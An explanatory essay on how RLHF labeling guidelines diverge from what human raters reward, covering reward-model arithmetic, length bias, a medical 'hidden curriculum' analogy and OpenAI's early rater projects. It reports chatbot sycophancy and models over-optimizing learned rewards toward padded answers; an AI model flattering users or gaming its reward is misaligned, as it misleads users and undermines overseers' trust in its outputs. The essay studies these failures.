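# Gaps between written labeling guidelines and what human raters reward

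## How written guidelines reach a model through its raters

A company that builds a chatbot usually writes down what it wants a good answer to look like. Some of this writing may be public, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. A document of this type is called a specification. Other instructions, called labeling guidelines, tell the people who judge the model's answers during training how to compare or score them. These raters may be contractors, crowdworkers paid per task, or users who vote for one of two answers in a chat window.

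In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the usual way of training chatbots after 2022, the labeling guidelines affect the model only through the raters' choices. The developer has raters choose between answers, trains a second model to predict those choices, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If raters follow the guidelines, the chatbot's answers move closer to the guidelines. If raters favor answers that are longer, more confident or more flattering than the guidelines allow, the chatbot tends to give such answers too. Medical educators draw a similar distinction between the formal curriculum that lecturers teach and the informal and hidden curricula that students absorb on the ward.

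### One rule, from the document to the record

Length is a good test case because it is easy to see and many guidelines mention it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions for its final evaluations include "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" among the marks of a helpful answer. Apple has a similar criterion. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, obtained a confidential 170-page Apple document for raters and reported that it lists conciseness alongside truthfulness and harmfulness.

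The chip company NVIDIA published a more exact rule with its open collections of raters' choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters who consider two answers tied in every other respect "should prefer the shorter answer". The next version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), softens this to "you should slightly prefer the shorter one".

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer gives the time in two sentences, and another gives the same time in five paragraphs that include a history of the soft-boiled egg. Under NVIDIA's rule, a rater who finds both correct and equally clear should mark the short answer as slightly better, which is the weakest of the three preference strengths.

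Other developers use different rating screens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open RLHF projects, wrote instructions for a slider from 1 to 8 with no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie must still pick 4, which favors the first answer, or 5, which favors the second (*Comparison Labeling Instructions*, 2023). OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked yes or no for faults such as harmful advice, then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Under *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from Mercor, a company that supplies raters, raters also write down their reasons for a ranking and any trade-offs they made.

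Hardly any of this reaches the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into pairs, so nine ranked answers gave 36 comparisons, each containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Their labeling interface encouraged ties, but they dropped these before training. Developers often discard the strength of a preference too. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, notes that Anthropic's early raters also used an eight-point scale, which the company then reduced to a better-or-worse signal.

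The record for the egg question therefore shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other. It doesn't include the guideline or the rater's reasons, so a rater who picked the short answer to follow the guideline produces the same record as one who just likes short answers. The record also doesn't show whether the chosen answer was good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Records of this kind are called preference data, and NVIDIA's rule about length can reach the model only through them.

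### From choices to a score

The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above B's. The developer trains the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

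Inverting the formula gives the difference in reward as the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is how often raters prefer A. Suppose that raters see pairs of answers that are equally good except that one is longer, and they pick the longer one 60% of the time. The implied difference, d, is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the longer answer. Training settles on this value because the average loss, −0.6 ln sigmoid(d) − 0.4 ln sigmoid(−d), is lowest where sigmoid(d) equals 0.6. If the raters had followed NVIDIA's rule, d would have been negative.

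Whether a reward difference of 0.41 for length is large depends on the other differences in the score, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the formula's predictions. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 90% of the time. Correctness is then worth ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, far more than length. If the error is hard to spot and raters choose the correct answer only 55% of the time, correctness is worth about 0.20. If the two effects add, the long wrong answer then outscores the short correct one. These percentages are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any reward model that combines style and substance in one number.

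The formula also measures how often raters prefer an answer, not how strongly, which matters especially for a tie-breaking rule. NVIDIA's raters are supposed to prefer the shorter of two tied answers only slightly. But if they follow the rule so consistently that the shorter answer wins 95 of 100 tied pairs, the implied difference is ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, which is more than correctness earned in the example above. A team can correct for this if it keeps the strength ratings and uses them as weights. If it records only which answer won, it can't distinguish a slight preference that raters apply consistently from a strong one.

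### From a score to a trained model

In the last step the developer trains the chatbot itself. Stripped to its core, the objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the model's answers y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀, which in OpenAI's case had already learned from answers the raters wrote themselves. π is the model in training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as π makes its answers more probable than π₀ would have made them. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set it at 0.02, and added the penalty to keep the chatbot from over-optimizing, which means raising the score past the point where it still tracks what raters want.

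Neither the reward nor the penalty contains the guidelines. The penalty limits every change to the model, whether towards honesty or towards padding, and the reward is learned only from raters' choices. Training on these terms can turn a 60% lean among raters into a much stronger habit in the model.

Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, uses the same formula but trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Many developers also have language models do part of the judging. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and machine judgments used to train the latest models.

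### Four ways for the gap to open

A guideline may be silent on a point or too vague to guide raters. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, has raters score answers on three dimensions and then break ties by "overall user preference without detailed scoring criteria". Its template for the language model that also judges answers explicitly warns against length bias, but human raters get no criterion for breaking ties, when length is most likely to sway them. Lambert's 2023 instructions went further and defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful", which leaves raters to follow their own taste. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user where correction is called for, often enters the ratings this way. Lambert writes that it reflects human tendencies that often fall outside the criteria developers think to give raters.

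Sometimes the guideline is clear, but the rater cannot tell that an answer breaks it. NVIDIA's rule applies only to tied answers, and the 2024 version allows the weakest preference only where there is no difference in correctness, so a rater has to judge correctness before considering length. If the five paragraphs on eggs contain a false claim that the rater misses, or look more complete than they are, the rater will record a win for the long answer, honestly believing that the rule never applied. Telling raters to do some research on unfamiliar topics, as Lambert did, helps only when they realize they don't know enough to judge.

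Some raters see that an answer breaks the guidelines and prefer it anyway, because it is warmer or looks like more work. Developers tend to read this as a real preference that conflicts with the guidelines. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether such choices always reflect real preferences. Drawing on sixty years of survey research, they argue that some people have no opinion and answer only because someone asked, while others form an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out. Length is one feature that stands out. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found score differences of 15 points or more in about a fifth of the pairs of similar prompts. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a person may have good reason to score answers differently when the prompts are similar but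 not identical.

The reward model may also exaggerate a slight lean among raters. How often this happens is in dispute. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes sycophancy to the preferences themselves, not to a failure of reward modeling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly assumes that the reward model absorbs the raters' bias and the last stage of training amplifies it. But the first paper assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization. Under those assumptions a reward model cannot exaggerate, and a 60% lean always becomes a reward gap of 0.41. A real reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and has to extrapolate to answers unlike any in its data. If longer answers in the training set also happened to be more accurate, it may reward length itself. Similarly, the data doesn't record that the tie-breaking rule applies only to ties, so the reward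 model may learn to favor shorter answers in general.

These four faults all show up as a chatbot that gives overly long answers, but they need different fixes. Clearer wording helps if the guideline was vague, but does little for a rater who cannot spot the error. Retraining raters does not help if the fault arose in the reward model.

### When a departure is an error

The discussion so far has treated the guideline as the standard and a rater's departure from it as an error. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this is right for only one of three roles that raters can play.

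Coyne describes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would if they had the time. Any other answer is an error by definition, and the designers may overrule it. Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters this role when they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. In the role of evidence, raters know something that the designers do not. If a pharmacist rejects an answer about a drug dose that the guideline gives as a good example, the sensible response is to check the guideline. Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as which words it finds offensive, and then their disagreements are part of what the developer wants to measure. Authority belongs to a group that represents the public and whose decisions bind the developer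 whether or not they are correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". He does not think that a lone contractor has this authority. The group has to be a random or representative sample, and the developer has to consent.

Coyne argues that a rater's proper role depends on what the rater is judging. He treats judgments of factual accuracy as evidence about facts and judgments of offensiveness as evidence about community standards. He leaves to authority the question of whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Matters of style belong mainly to extension, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks. Length is closest to style, so on this account a rater who picks the longer of two tied answers against NVIDIA's rule has made a mistake. But Coyne adds that raters may know customers' tastes better than the designers do.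 In that case, a steady 60% preference for the longer answer would be an error in the data but also information about customers' tastes, which the designers might want to consider before discarding it.

Raters rarely learn which role they have. OpenAI's instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't specify whose idea of helpful counts, and Coyne expects the result to be "fragmentation", a mixture of guesses at company policy, personal judgments and guesses at what most people think. He suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree, but he offers no measurement. In OpenAI's paper, all 19 raters who answered a survey said that the instructions made their task clear. This seems to count against Coyne, but it doesn't settle much, because raters can find the instructions clear and apply them consistently while interpreting them differently. Ghafouri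 and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

Coyne recommends that developers split the overall judgment into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts when two conflict. He replies that a single overall choice already weights the dimensions, but nobody has chosen the weights. The long wrong answer that beat the short correct one above is an example. He leaves open whether sycophancy also comes partly from giving raters the wrong role.

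## The hidden curriculum in medical schools

Medical training is an older case of written teaching that competes with daily rewards. Medical students typically spend their first years in lectures and seminars, then join hospital teams as clerks, the most junior members. Senior doctors show the clerks how the work gets done and write evaluations that help decide who gets which job later. Since the 1990s, medical educators have argued that students often learn something different on the ward than in lectures, and that they tend to follow what they learn on the ward.

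These lessons are usually called the hidden curriculum, a term from research on ordinary schools. According to *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, the term gained importance in 1968 through Philip Jackson, who applied it to the tacit ways people pick up knowledge and behavior outside their scheduled courses. Hafferty and Franks (1994) brought the idea into medicine in *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*, at a time when doctors and the public were calling for more ethics teaching in medical schools. They doubted that more courses would do much by themselves, but they also challenged the common view that no course can shape how a doctor behaves. They saw all of medical training as moral instruction, with the ethics course as one small part of it.

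### Three curricula on one ward

Four years later, in *Beyond curriculum reform*, Hafferty tried to explain why a century of reforms had changed so little. He argued that reformers kept rewriting courses when they should have looked at what students learn. He divided medical training into a formal, an informal and a hidden curriculum. To illustrate all three, suppose a school wants its students to be honest with patients about being students.

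The formal curriculum is what the school says it teaches. Here it includes a class on talking to patients, in which everyone practices saying "I'm a medical student".

The informal curriculum is what people teach each other in daily work. Hafferty described it as "unscripted, predominantly ad hoc, and highly interpersonal". On the ward, a resident (a qualified doctor still in specialist training) who is running late introduces the clerk as "Doctor Lee" because fewer patients then object to the examination, and the clerk doesn't correct the title.

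The hidden curriculum is the influence that an institution's structure and culture have on its students. At the end of a clinical placement, a senior doctor fills in a form that rates the student on knowledge, efficiency and teamwork, but not on honesty with patients. Nobody has told the student that honesty counts for less, but a student who gets through patients quickly will get the better evaluation.

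Hafferty suggested four places where a school could look for its hidden curriculum: its policies, its evaluations, its decisions about resources and its slang. The distinction between the informal and the hidden curriculum is useful in practice because a dean can talk to the resident, but the next resident will have the same number of patients to see, and the next clerk will get the same form. Later writers, including Hafferty himself, often blur the distinction. A definition he wrote with Joseph O'Donnell, which the 2025 review quotes, covers customs and rituals but particularly what learners experience in their interactions, much of which he would earlier have called informal. These influences also reach the classroom. Hafferty, Gaufberg and O'Donnell (2015), in *The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in “On Doctoring” Courses*, looked for them in a type of course that medical schools had only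 recently added to the formal program.

### What clerks say they did

Most of the evidence comes from asking students. Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis (1994), in *Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion*, mailed an anonymous survey to the 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six medical schools in Pennsylvania, and 665 (36%) replied. Of these, 98% had heard doctors speak of patients in derogatory terms, and 61% had seen other team members do something they considered unethical. Over half of that 61% felt like accomplices. Of all who replied, 58% said they had done something unethical themselves, 52% said they had misled a patient, and 62% believed that at least some of their ethical principles had eroded or disappeared.

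Because so few students replied, the percentages may be misleading, since those with a guilty conscience or a grievance may have been more likely to answer. If none of the students who didn't reply felt any erosion, the figure for everyone surveyed would be about 22% rather than 62%. If all of them did, it would be about 86%. Even the lower figure means that more than 400 students at six schools thought they had lost some of their principles.

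Feudtner and colleagues also tested whether the ward's pressures were linked to this loss, controlling for other factors. They compared odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Students who had witnessed unethical behavior had 1.37 times the odds of having acted improperly themselves for fear of a poor evaluation, and 1.45 times the odds of having done so to fit in with the team. Students who had acted improperly for fear of a poor evaluation had 2.25 times the odds of reporting erosion, and those who had done so to fit in had 1.78 times the odds.

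The paper's summary describes such students as twice as likely to report erosion, which overstates the difference, since most respondents reported it. If 55% of the other students reported it, odds 2.25 times as high would correspond to about 73%. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a student who has misled a patient may be more likely to notice or remember teammates doing the same.

Since 80% reported misleading a patient, acting unethically, or both, and 58% reported an unethical act, about 22% reported misleading a patient but no unethical act. Some of them may have had a good reason, such as sparing a frightened patient. Others may have come to see it as normal, as the idea of a hidden curriculum predicts, but the percentages don't show how many belong to each group.

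For *The hidden curriculum in undergraduate medical education*, Lempp and Seale (2004) interviewed 36 students from all five years of one British medical school, chosen by random and quota sampling. Twenty-one students described 29 incidents in which a teacher humiliated a student, and 19 of these had happened to the speaker. In 11 of the incidents the student couldn't answer a question that the teacher kept repeating, and in 8 the teacher criticized the student's examination of a patient. Senior staff were responsible for about three quarters of the incidents. Students often made excuses for the teachers or blamed themselves.

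Lempp and Seale argue that students learn from such scenes how much hierarchy matters. Thirteen students spoke of needing to impress senior doctors, who could help them get prestigious jobs. Half of the 36 students thought that competition rather than cooperation defines medicine. This view was more common among clinical students (16 of 23) than among those who had not yet started clinical work (2 of 13). The study compared different students at a single point in time, so the difference is consistent with the ward changing students' views but does not prove it.

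The timetable was a smaller example of the same process. Twenty-five students complained of haphazard teaching, and many described turning up for sessions that the teacher had forgotten or skipped. Eventually some students stopped coming too. The written rule applied to everyone, and both teachers and students learned to ignore it. The motive still matters, because a student who stays away to avoid wasting a morning hasn't necessarily decided that attendance is unimportant.

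Lempp and Seale note that they relied on accounts rather than observation, and that secret observation would perhaps be unethical. They also rarely compare an incident with something specific the school had taught. For example, humiliation teaches deference, but they don't quote a lecture that taught the opposite.

### The dispute over empathy scores

Empathy seemed easier to measure. In *The devil is in the third year*, Hojat, Vergare and colleagues (2009) used the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy, on which students rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 7. They found that scores fell significantly during the third year, when the curriculum turns to patient care. The decline was similar for men and women, across specialties, and both among 121 students whose results the researchers could match over time and among the other 335. According to Thomas Jefferson University's *Medical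 Students Become Less Empathic Toward Patients Throughout Medical School*, Hojat later led a national study that again pointed to a decline. That study was cross-sectional, so it compared students at different stages instead of following the same students over time.

Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010), in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*, reexamined 11 studies from 2000 to 2008. Researchers usually add up the ratings on all the statements, which makes small differences look large. On the Jefferson Scale, for example, a drop of 0.2 points per statement becomes a drop of 4 points in the total. Colliver and colleagues converted the totals back to an average rating per statement and found a mean drop of 0.2 points, on scales with five, seven or nine points. The results ranged from a drop of 0.5 to a gain of 0.1.

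They also doubted that the 0.2 was real. In the four studies that allowed a comparison, the response rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the first and last stages of training, and scores tended to be higher when response rates were higher. The true decline may have been larger if burned-out students stopped answering, or smaller if the more empathic students saw no need to answer again.

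The matched group in Hojat's 2009 study, which appeared too late for this review, partly addresses the objection. The average score of the same 121 people can't drop merely because others left, although people who keep filling in forms may not be typical. An average can also obscure a serious change in a few students. If one student in ten fell by two points per statement and nobody else changed, the mean would drop by 0.2 points.

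The more damaging criticism concerns the scales. Students rate their own empathy, and Colliver and colleagues knew of no work that had checked these ratings against what patients perceive. Two scales meant to measure the same quality correlated at only 0.41 among 193 students, so they share about 17% of their variance. Students on clinical rotations may also report less empathy because their new responsibilities feel overwhelming, even if they treat patients the same way as before.

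Later work has also cast doubt on the claim that medical school erodes empathy. The University of Chicago's *Study challenges perception that empathy erodes during medical school* describes 2017 research in which scores on other empathy measures and computer tasks improved during training, in contrast to results on the Jefferson Scale. Newton and Vaskalis, in *Empathic Divergence*, argue that students need to learn to blunt part of their emotional response while still understanding the patient. If they are right, some of the decline reflects students learning a skill. Their article appeared in a lesser-known journal, but the other objections don't depend on it.

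Where a decline occurs, the school may be able to prevent it. *Humanism at heart* followed 209 students at Robert Wood Johnson Medical School whose clerkships included a compulsory program in humanism and professionalism. The students blogged about their experiences, talked through significant events and discussed fiction and film. Their Jefferson scores showed no significant decline between the first and last clerkships. The study only compared scores before and after the program, so the program may have protected these students, or their scores might have held steady without it.

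### Washing hands beside a senior colleague

A better test is to watch what people do. Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, sent trained observers into several units of a Chicago hospital before and after it moved to a new building. Hospital workers know they should wash their hands after touching a patient, taking off gloves or handling contaminated equipment. The observers recorded whether workers did so on 721 such occasions. They didn't explain the purpose of the study, and if anyone asked, they said they were monitoring infection control.

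The researchers ranked staff from senior physicians down to housekeeping and transport workers. When someone of higher rank was in the room and had not washed, 12 of 89 workers (13%) washed their hands. In all other situations, 246 of 632 (39%) did. The odds of washing for a worker with a higher-ranking person who didn't wash were about a fifth of those for a worker who entered a room alone (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5). A peer who didn't wash had a weaker effect in the same direction.

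When a senior did wash their hands, a worker's odds of washing were 0.8 times those of a worker alone, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.3, which is compatible with no effect. In this hospital, a bad example made people less likely to follow the written rule, but a good example had no measurable effect.

The gap may have other explanations. Members of a hurried team may all skip handwashing without copying one another, and Lankford and colleagues themselves mention time pressure. Washing after these occasions also fell from 53% to 23% in the new hospital, even though it had a sink in every patient room. The researchers suggest several reasons, including busier wards, temporary nurses, unfamiliar surroundings and the loss of the hallway sinks. In Hafferty's terms, the layout and staffing are part of the hidden curriculum, while the senior colleague's example is part of the informal curriculum.

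The study is limited as evidence about medical students because its analysis of role models left them out. The observers saw few of them and found their rank hard to place. The analysis also covers only the time that senior and junior staff spent in the same room, and a nurse who doesn't wash their hands beside a careless surgeon may well wash them at the next bed.

Interviews give a more favorable picture of role models than Lankford's counts do. For *Hand hygiene behavior among Sri Lankan medical students during COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2021 study, researchers interviewed 12 students for about ten minutes each. The students described senior physicians as good role models and credited nurses with reminding them to clean their hands, though they said some junior staff set a bad example. At the school Lempp and Seale studied, 26 of the 36 students named 46 staff members who had encouraged or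 inspired them, including teachers they admired for how they treated patients. Lehmann (2018), in *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism*, a position paper for the American College of Physicians, likewise counts admirable conduct among the things students learn on the ward. *The Hidden Curriculum*, a 2019 article, describes a hospital's corridors and call rooms as a classroom that can be more memorable than the official one. That would apply equally to a doctor who sits down to explain a diagnosis and to one who mocks the patient outside the door. The claim that the ward overrides the lectures is therefore too general, since the ward often reinforces them and probably teaches some things, such as how to break bad news, that lectures convey poorly.

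### The causal claim in steps

Stripped of its examples, the argument about the hidden curriculum makes four claims:

1. The school teaches a standard.
2. On the ward, senior staff or the institution praise, grade or practice something else.
3. Trainees notice, and act accordingly while someone is watching or grading them.
4. They adopt the new conduct, so that it continues when nobody is watching and no longer seems to them a departure from the standard.

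The gap between teaching and practice is well documented, though mostly through students' own judgments. Compliance has the best support, because Lankford and colleagues observed it and Feudtner and colleagues linked misconduct to fear of a poor evaluation. Adoption has the weakest support, because the empathy scores meant to show it probably don't, and students who report that their principles have eroded still remember those principles well enough to notice the change.

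Students can comply with a ward's habits without adopting them as their own. *Moving beyond the theoretical* reports on focus groups in which third- and fourth-year students discussed ethical problems from their clerkships. They understood the theory and recognized the problems, but felt unable to act because of their position in the hierarchy. On this account, the lectures had worked, but the students lacked the standing to apply them. They wanted training in what a clerk can do about such problems. These students might behave quite differently as senior doctors, unlike students who had adopted the ward's habits.

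The list also doesn't distinguish example from reward. Nobody graded the nurses in Lankford's hospital on whether they copied a careless doctor, whereas Lempp and Seale's students wanted to please people who could help their careers. Punishing people who set a bad example may change little if an institution's evaluations still reward the same conduct.

### What carries over to AI models

The hidden curriculum argument was made about people, and whether it fits AI models has to be tested case by case. Labeling guidelines correspond to the formal curriculum, and raters' choices correspond to the senior doctor's praise and grades. Developers can use their records to look up what the guidelines asked for, count how often raters chose something else, and check whether the trained model moved in the same direction. Medical researchers mostly lacked this kind of evidence. The counterpart of adoption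 is whether the model keeps the habit on prompts unlike those the raters judged.

RLHF differs from medical training in ways that matter here. A clerk has learned a standard in lectures and can resent the ward for departing from it. In standard RLHF the model is not given the guidelines, so it has no taught standard to keep while complying with a different one. Example and reward also enter at different stages, example through the answers that raters write and reward through their choices between answers. The asymmetry between good and bad example in Lankford's hospital has no obvious parallel in the reward stage, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 60% preference for short answers the same weight as a 60% preference for long ones.

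Raters resemble medical students more closely than the model does in that they read the guidelines and then learn what the firm accepts from supervisors' corrections, quality scores and pay. If a firm pays per task and rarely checks the work, a conscientious rater who looks up a drug dose earns less per hour than one who guesses. Hafferty's advice to examine evaluations and resources would then apply to the firm that employs the raters, starting with how it scores their work and how much time it allows for each comparison.

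## OpenAI's early raters and the effect of close supervision

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI trained language models on raters' choices in three projects. In the first, the researchers wrote short instructions and left most of the quality control to an outside firm. They were unhappy with what the raters rewarded, so in the next two projects they trained the raters themselves, answered questions and compared the raters' choices with their own.

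### Summaries that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, provided the raters, who read a text and picked the best of four summaries. The instructions were a few lines long and didn't mention copying. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 of their own comparisons.

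After training on 60,000 rated examples, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summary to the one written by a person for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They liked an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, slightly better than the model's.

Ziegler and colleagues had wanted a model that could also condense a text in its own words, and they offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles for unsupported statements, and the copying model was accurate on 26 of the posts and 29 of the articles. A version first trained on summaries written by people copied far less, but it was accurate on only 11 and 20. A rater who followed the instructions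 exactly would therefore often choose the copy. On this explanation, the raters did their job correctly, but their instructions penalized invention and not copying.

The second explanation is that raters took a shortcut. A rater can quickly see that a sentence is copied from the source, but needs much longer to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful, so looking mainly for copying saves time. Ziegler and colleagues thought something like this had to be happening, because accuracy alone didn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people.

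Later work weakened that argument for the news articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used more carefully trained raters, who also scored the first three sentences of an article above the human summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 out of 7. The researchers sampled 143 judgments and examined the 20 in which the copied sentences won by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article, so the raters were right to mark these summaries down. The summaries were probably highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

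The Reddit posts provide the better evidence that the 2019 raters had used a shortcut. Those raters preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, whereas Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly with their raters. The two tests weren't identical, since the later project kept only posts whose summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths.

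### How the 2019 raters learned what would pass

Scale first taught the task to a few trusted raters and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into its freelancers' work and removed anyone who did badly on them. Sometimes it also compared answers with a small set that the researchers had labeled. To keep the work, freelancers therefore had to choose mostly what the trusted raters would have chosen. If the trusted raters shared a preference for copied sentences, choosing those sentences would have counted as correct.

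The agreement rates are weak evidence of such a shared habit. On Reddit summaries, two raters picked the same one of four options 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so 38% of the time. The margins of error are wide, at 2 and 5 percentage points respectively. But when the task was to choose the most cheerful continuation of a story, the raters agreed more with the researchers (44%) than with each other (38%).

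The checks on raters were weaker because raters judged the model's newest answers while training was still running. Scale had to return their choices quickly, so by the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model. The test questions also came from the original model, so as training changed the model's style, raters could in principle tell a test from real work.

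The raters also had no way to raise an alarm. During the work on cheerful continuations, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever raters liked least. Raters followed their instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep while this happened. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

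### Training the raters

For the 2020 project, the researchers dropped this live feedback loop and sent raters large batches of comparisons instead. They also changed how they worked with raters. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and talked through their disagreements before writing the instructions. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

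After training, raters wrote down their interpretation of a summary before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they differed from others. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers fired the weakest performers. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to take shortcuts.

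The written instructions were longer than in 2019. They listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post down to conciseness and style, and gave more weight to those nearer the top. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, which raters were expected to "pick up through practice and feedback on our website." The people who wrote the instructions also supervised the raters.

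The following table gives the agreement rates on Reddit summaries. Raters chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so the agreement rates expected from guessing also differ.

| | 2019 (best of four) | 2020 (better of two) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Researcher and researcher | 61% | 73% |
| Rater and researcher | 38% | 77% |
| Rater and rater | 46% | 69% |

The two years can be roughly compared by how far each pair got from chance (0%) to perfect agreement (100%). Researchers got about 48% of the way with each other in 2019 and 46% in 2020, so the task had not become much easier to agree on. Raters and researchers went from 17% to 54%. The 2020 figures come from the summaries for which Stiennon and colleagues had the most labels of their own. Across all the training data, they estimated raw agreement between raters and researchers at 73%.

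In 2020 raters agreed with the researchers more often than with each other, the reverse of the 2019 result for Reddit summaries. We would expect this if raters shared a standard but made different mistakes in applying it. Majority votes help in that case because individual mistakes cancel out. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters share a habit, as they may have in 2019, a majority vote only makes the resulting labels look more certain. In both projects most comparisons used for training came from a single rater, since extra votes cost money that could buy more comparisons.

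The new model also copied much less, but its starting model could account for most of that change, even if the raters' preferences had stayed the same. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from human summaries, while the 2019 copying model did not. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same starting point with their own raters, and it cut the share of copied sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%. Those raters still preferred the copying model to this version 80% of the time.

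### Length, despite the controls

The researchers expected summary length to distort the ratings and tried to limit it. They kept only posts whose human summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and they asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. The trained model still moved toward longer summaries within that limit because raters preferred them.

Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length with a statistical model that predicted each choice from which system had written each summary and how the lengths compared. When they set the difference in length to zero, the preference for the trained models over human summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, and the largest model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model that had learned only from human summaries. A longer summary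 can cover more of a post, and the instructions ranked conciseness fifth of six, so some of the raters' preference for longer summaries may have been what the researchers asked for.

The reward model favored length more than the raters did. The researchers had raters edit summaries to improve them, then asked other raters to choose between the original and the edited version. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the largest reward model both chose the improved version about 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, people chose it about 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Closer supervision of raters can't remove the extra bias in the reward model. Much larger datasets with less supervision later showed a preference for length as well.

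### Two sets of priorities for InstructGPT

InstructGPT posed a harder problem, because its raters judged answers to almost any request that OpenAI's customers might type, including offensive or dangerous ones. Ouyang and colleagues used a four-part test to select about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork, a freelance platform, and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on each task. They also wrote answers to delicate requests, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7, and named the groups or topics for which they felt they could recognize offensive speech. The researchers then used their judgment to make the final selection. As in 2020, they trained new raters and provided detailed written instructions and a shared chat room.

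The raters who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. This suggests that ordinary contractors could judge these answers about as consistently as selected ones. It doesn't show that screening was useless, because the test was meant to find people who notice harmful content, and raters can agree with each other without agreeing with the researchers.

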